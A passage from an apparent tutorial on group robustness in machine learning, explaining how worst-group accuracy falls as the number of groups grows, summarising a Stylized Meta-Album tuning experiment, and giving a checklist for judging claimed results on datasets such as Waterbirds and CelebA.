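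Having more groups creates a bias in the opposite direction, because worst-group accuracy is a minimum, and the minimum of several noisy measurements tends to fall as their number grows. The table gives the expected measured worst-group accuracy for a model that is 90% accurate on every group, when the validation set contains 24 examples per group.

| Number of groups | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
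| Expected worst-group accuracy (%) | 90.0 | 83.5 | 78.1 | 73.6 |

The model is equally good on every group in all four columns. This drop makes results hard to compare across datasets with different numbers of groups, but it doesn't necessarily change which model looks best on a given dataset, because every model's score falls.

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) show the effect on tuning experimentally in *Stylized Meta-Album*. They used an algorithm to redraw photographs in the style of other images, such as cloud photographs or Fauvist paintings, and treated the style as the spurious attribute. With $K$ classes and $K$ styles, there are $K^2$ groups. In the training data, each class appears mostly in one style, because they kept only a small share of its images in the other styles. The validation and test sets contain every group in balanced numbers.

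As $K$ grew, worst-group accuracy on some of the smaller datasets fell almost to zero, even though average accuracy stayed fairly high. This makes settings hard to tune, because many of them can tie at a worst-group accuracy of zero, and the search then cannot rank them. The texture dataset, for example, has 120 original images per class, a fifth of which go into validation, so each group has at most about 24 validation images. If ten groups of that size each had a true accuracy of 10%, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of them scored zero.

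Mussard and colleagues propose tuning by the average accuracy of the three worst groups. They tested this rule on the texture dataset by training on group-balanced subsamples, with 50 final runs for each number of groups. With 16 or more groups, it gave higher worst-group accuracy on the test set than tuning by worst-group accuracy did. With 64 groups, even tuning by plain average accuracy worked slightly better than tuning by worst-group accuracy.

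The result for average accuracy depends on the balanced validation set, in which rare combinations count about as much as common ones. If the validation set had the training mix, average accuracy would mostly reflect the common groups and would be a poor guide for the same reasons that ERM fails on Waterbirds. Averaging accuracy over the three worst groups still requires a group label for every validation example, and it would make less sense on Waterbirds, which has only four groups.

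### A checklist for judging a claimed result

1. List every use of group labels, including early stopping, tuning and settings copied from another paper. If a table marks a method as free of group labels, read the caption and the section on model selection to find out what the mark covers.

2. Find the number of validation examples in the smallest group. The total number of labels can be large even when this number is tiny. If the paper compares dozens of settings on so few examples, a rerun with different validation examples might select a different model.

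3. Check how the authors selected the baselines. A new method chosen by worst-group accuracy should face an ERM model chosen the same way. On Waterbirds, that alone added more than 5 points to ERM in Sohoni and colleagues' experiments.

4. Compare the mix of groups in the validation set with the mix in the training set, because extra minority examples make selection easier than it would be on a random sample of the training data.

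5. Make sure that nobody fitted a classifier on the same examples that ranked it. If the validation set does both jobs, look for cross-validated scores or a second held-out set.

6. Find out what the reported uncertainty includes. ProME's 89.3 ± 0.5 on CelebA describes the variation between three training runs, all tested on the same images. With only 180 blond men in the test set, the standard error from the choice of test images is about 2.3 points at that accuracy. A lead of one point over another method is therefore weak evidence, even if both methods vary little between runs.

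7. Look for a run without group labels in selection, such as one that keeps the final checkpoint or uses worst-cluster accuracy. The gap between that run and the headline result shows how much the labels contributed. For a user who has no group labels, the run without them is the relevant result.
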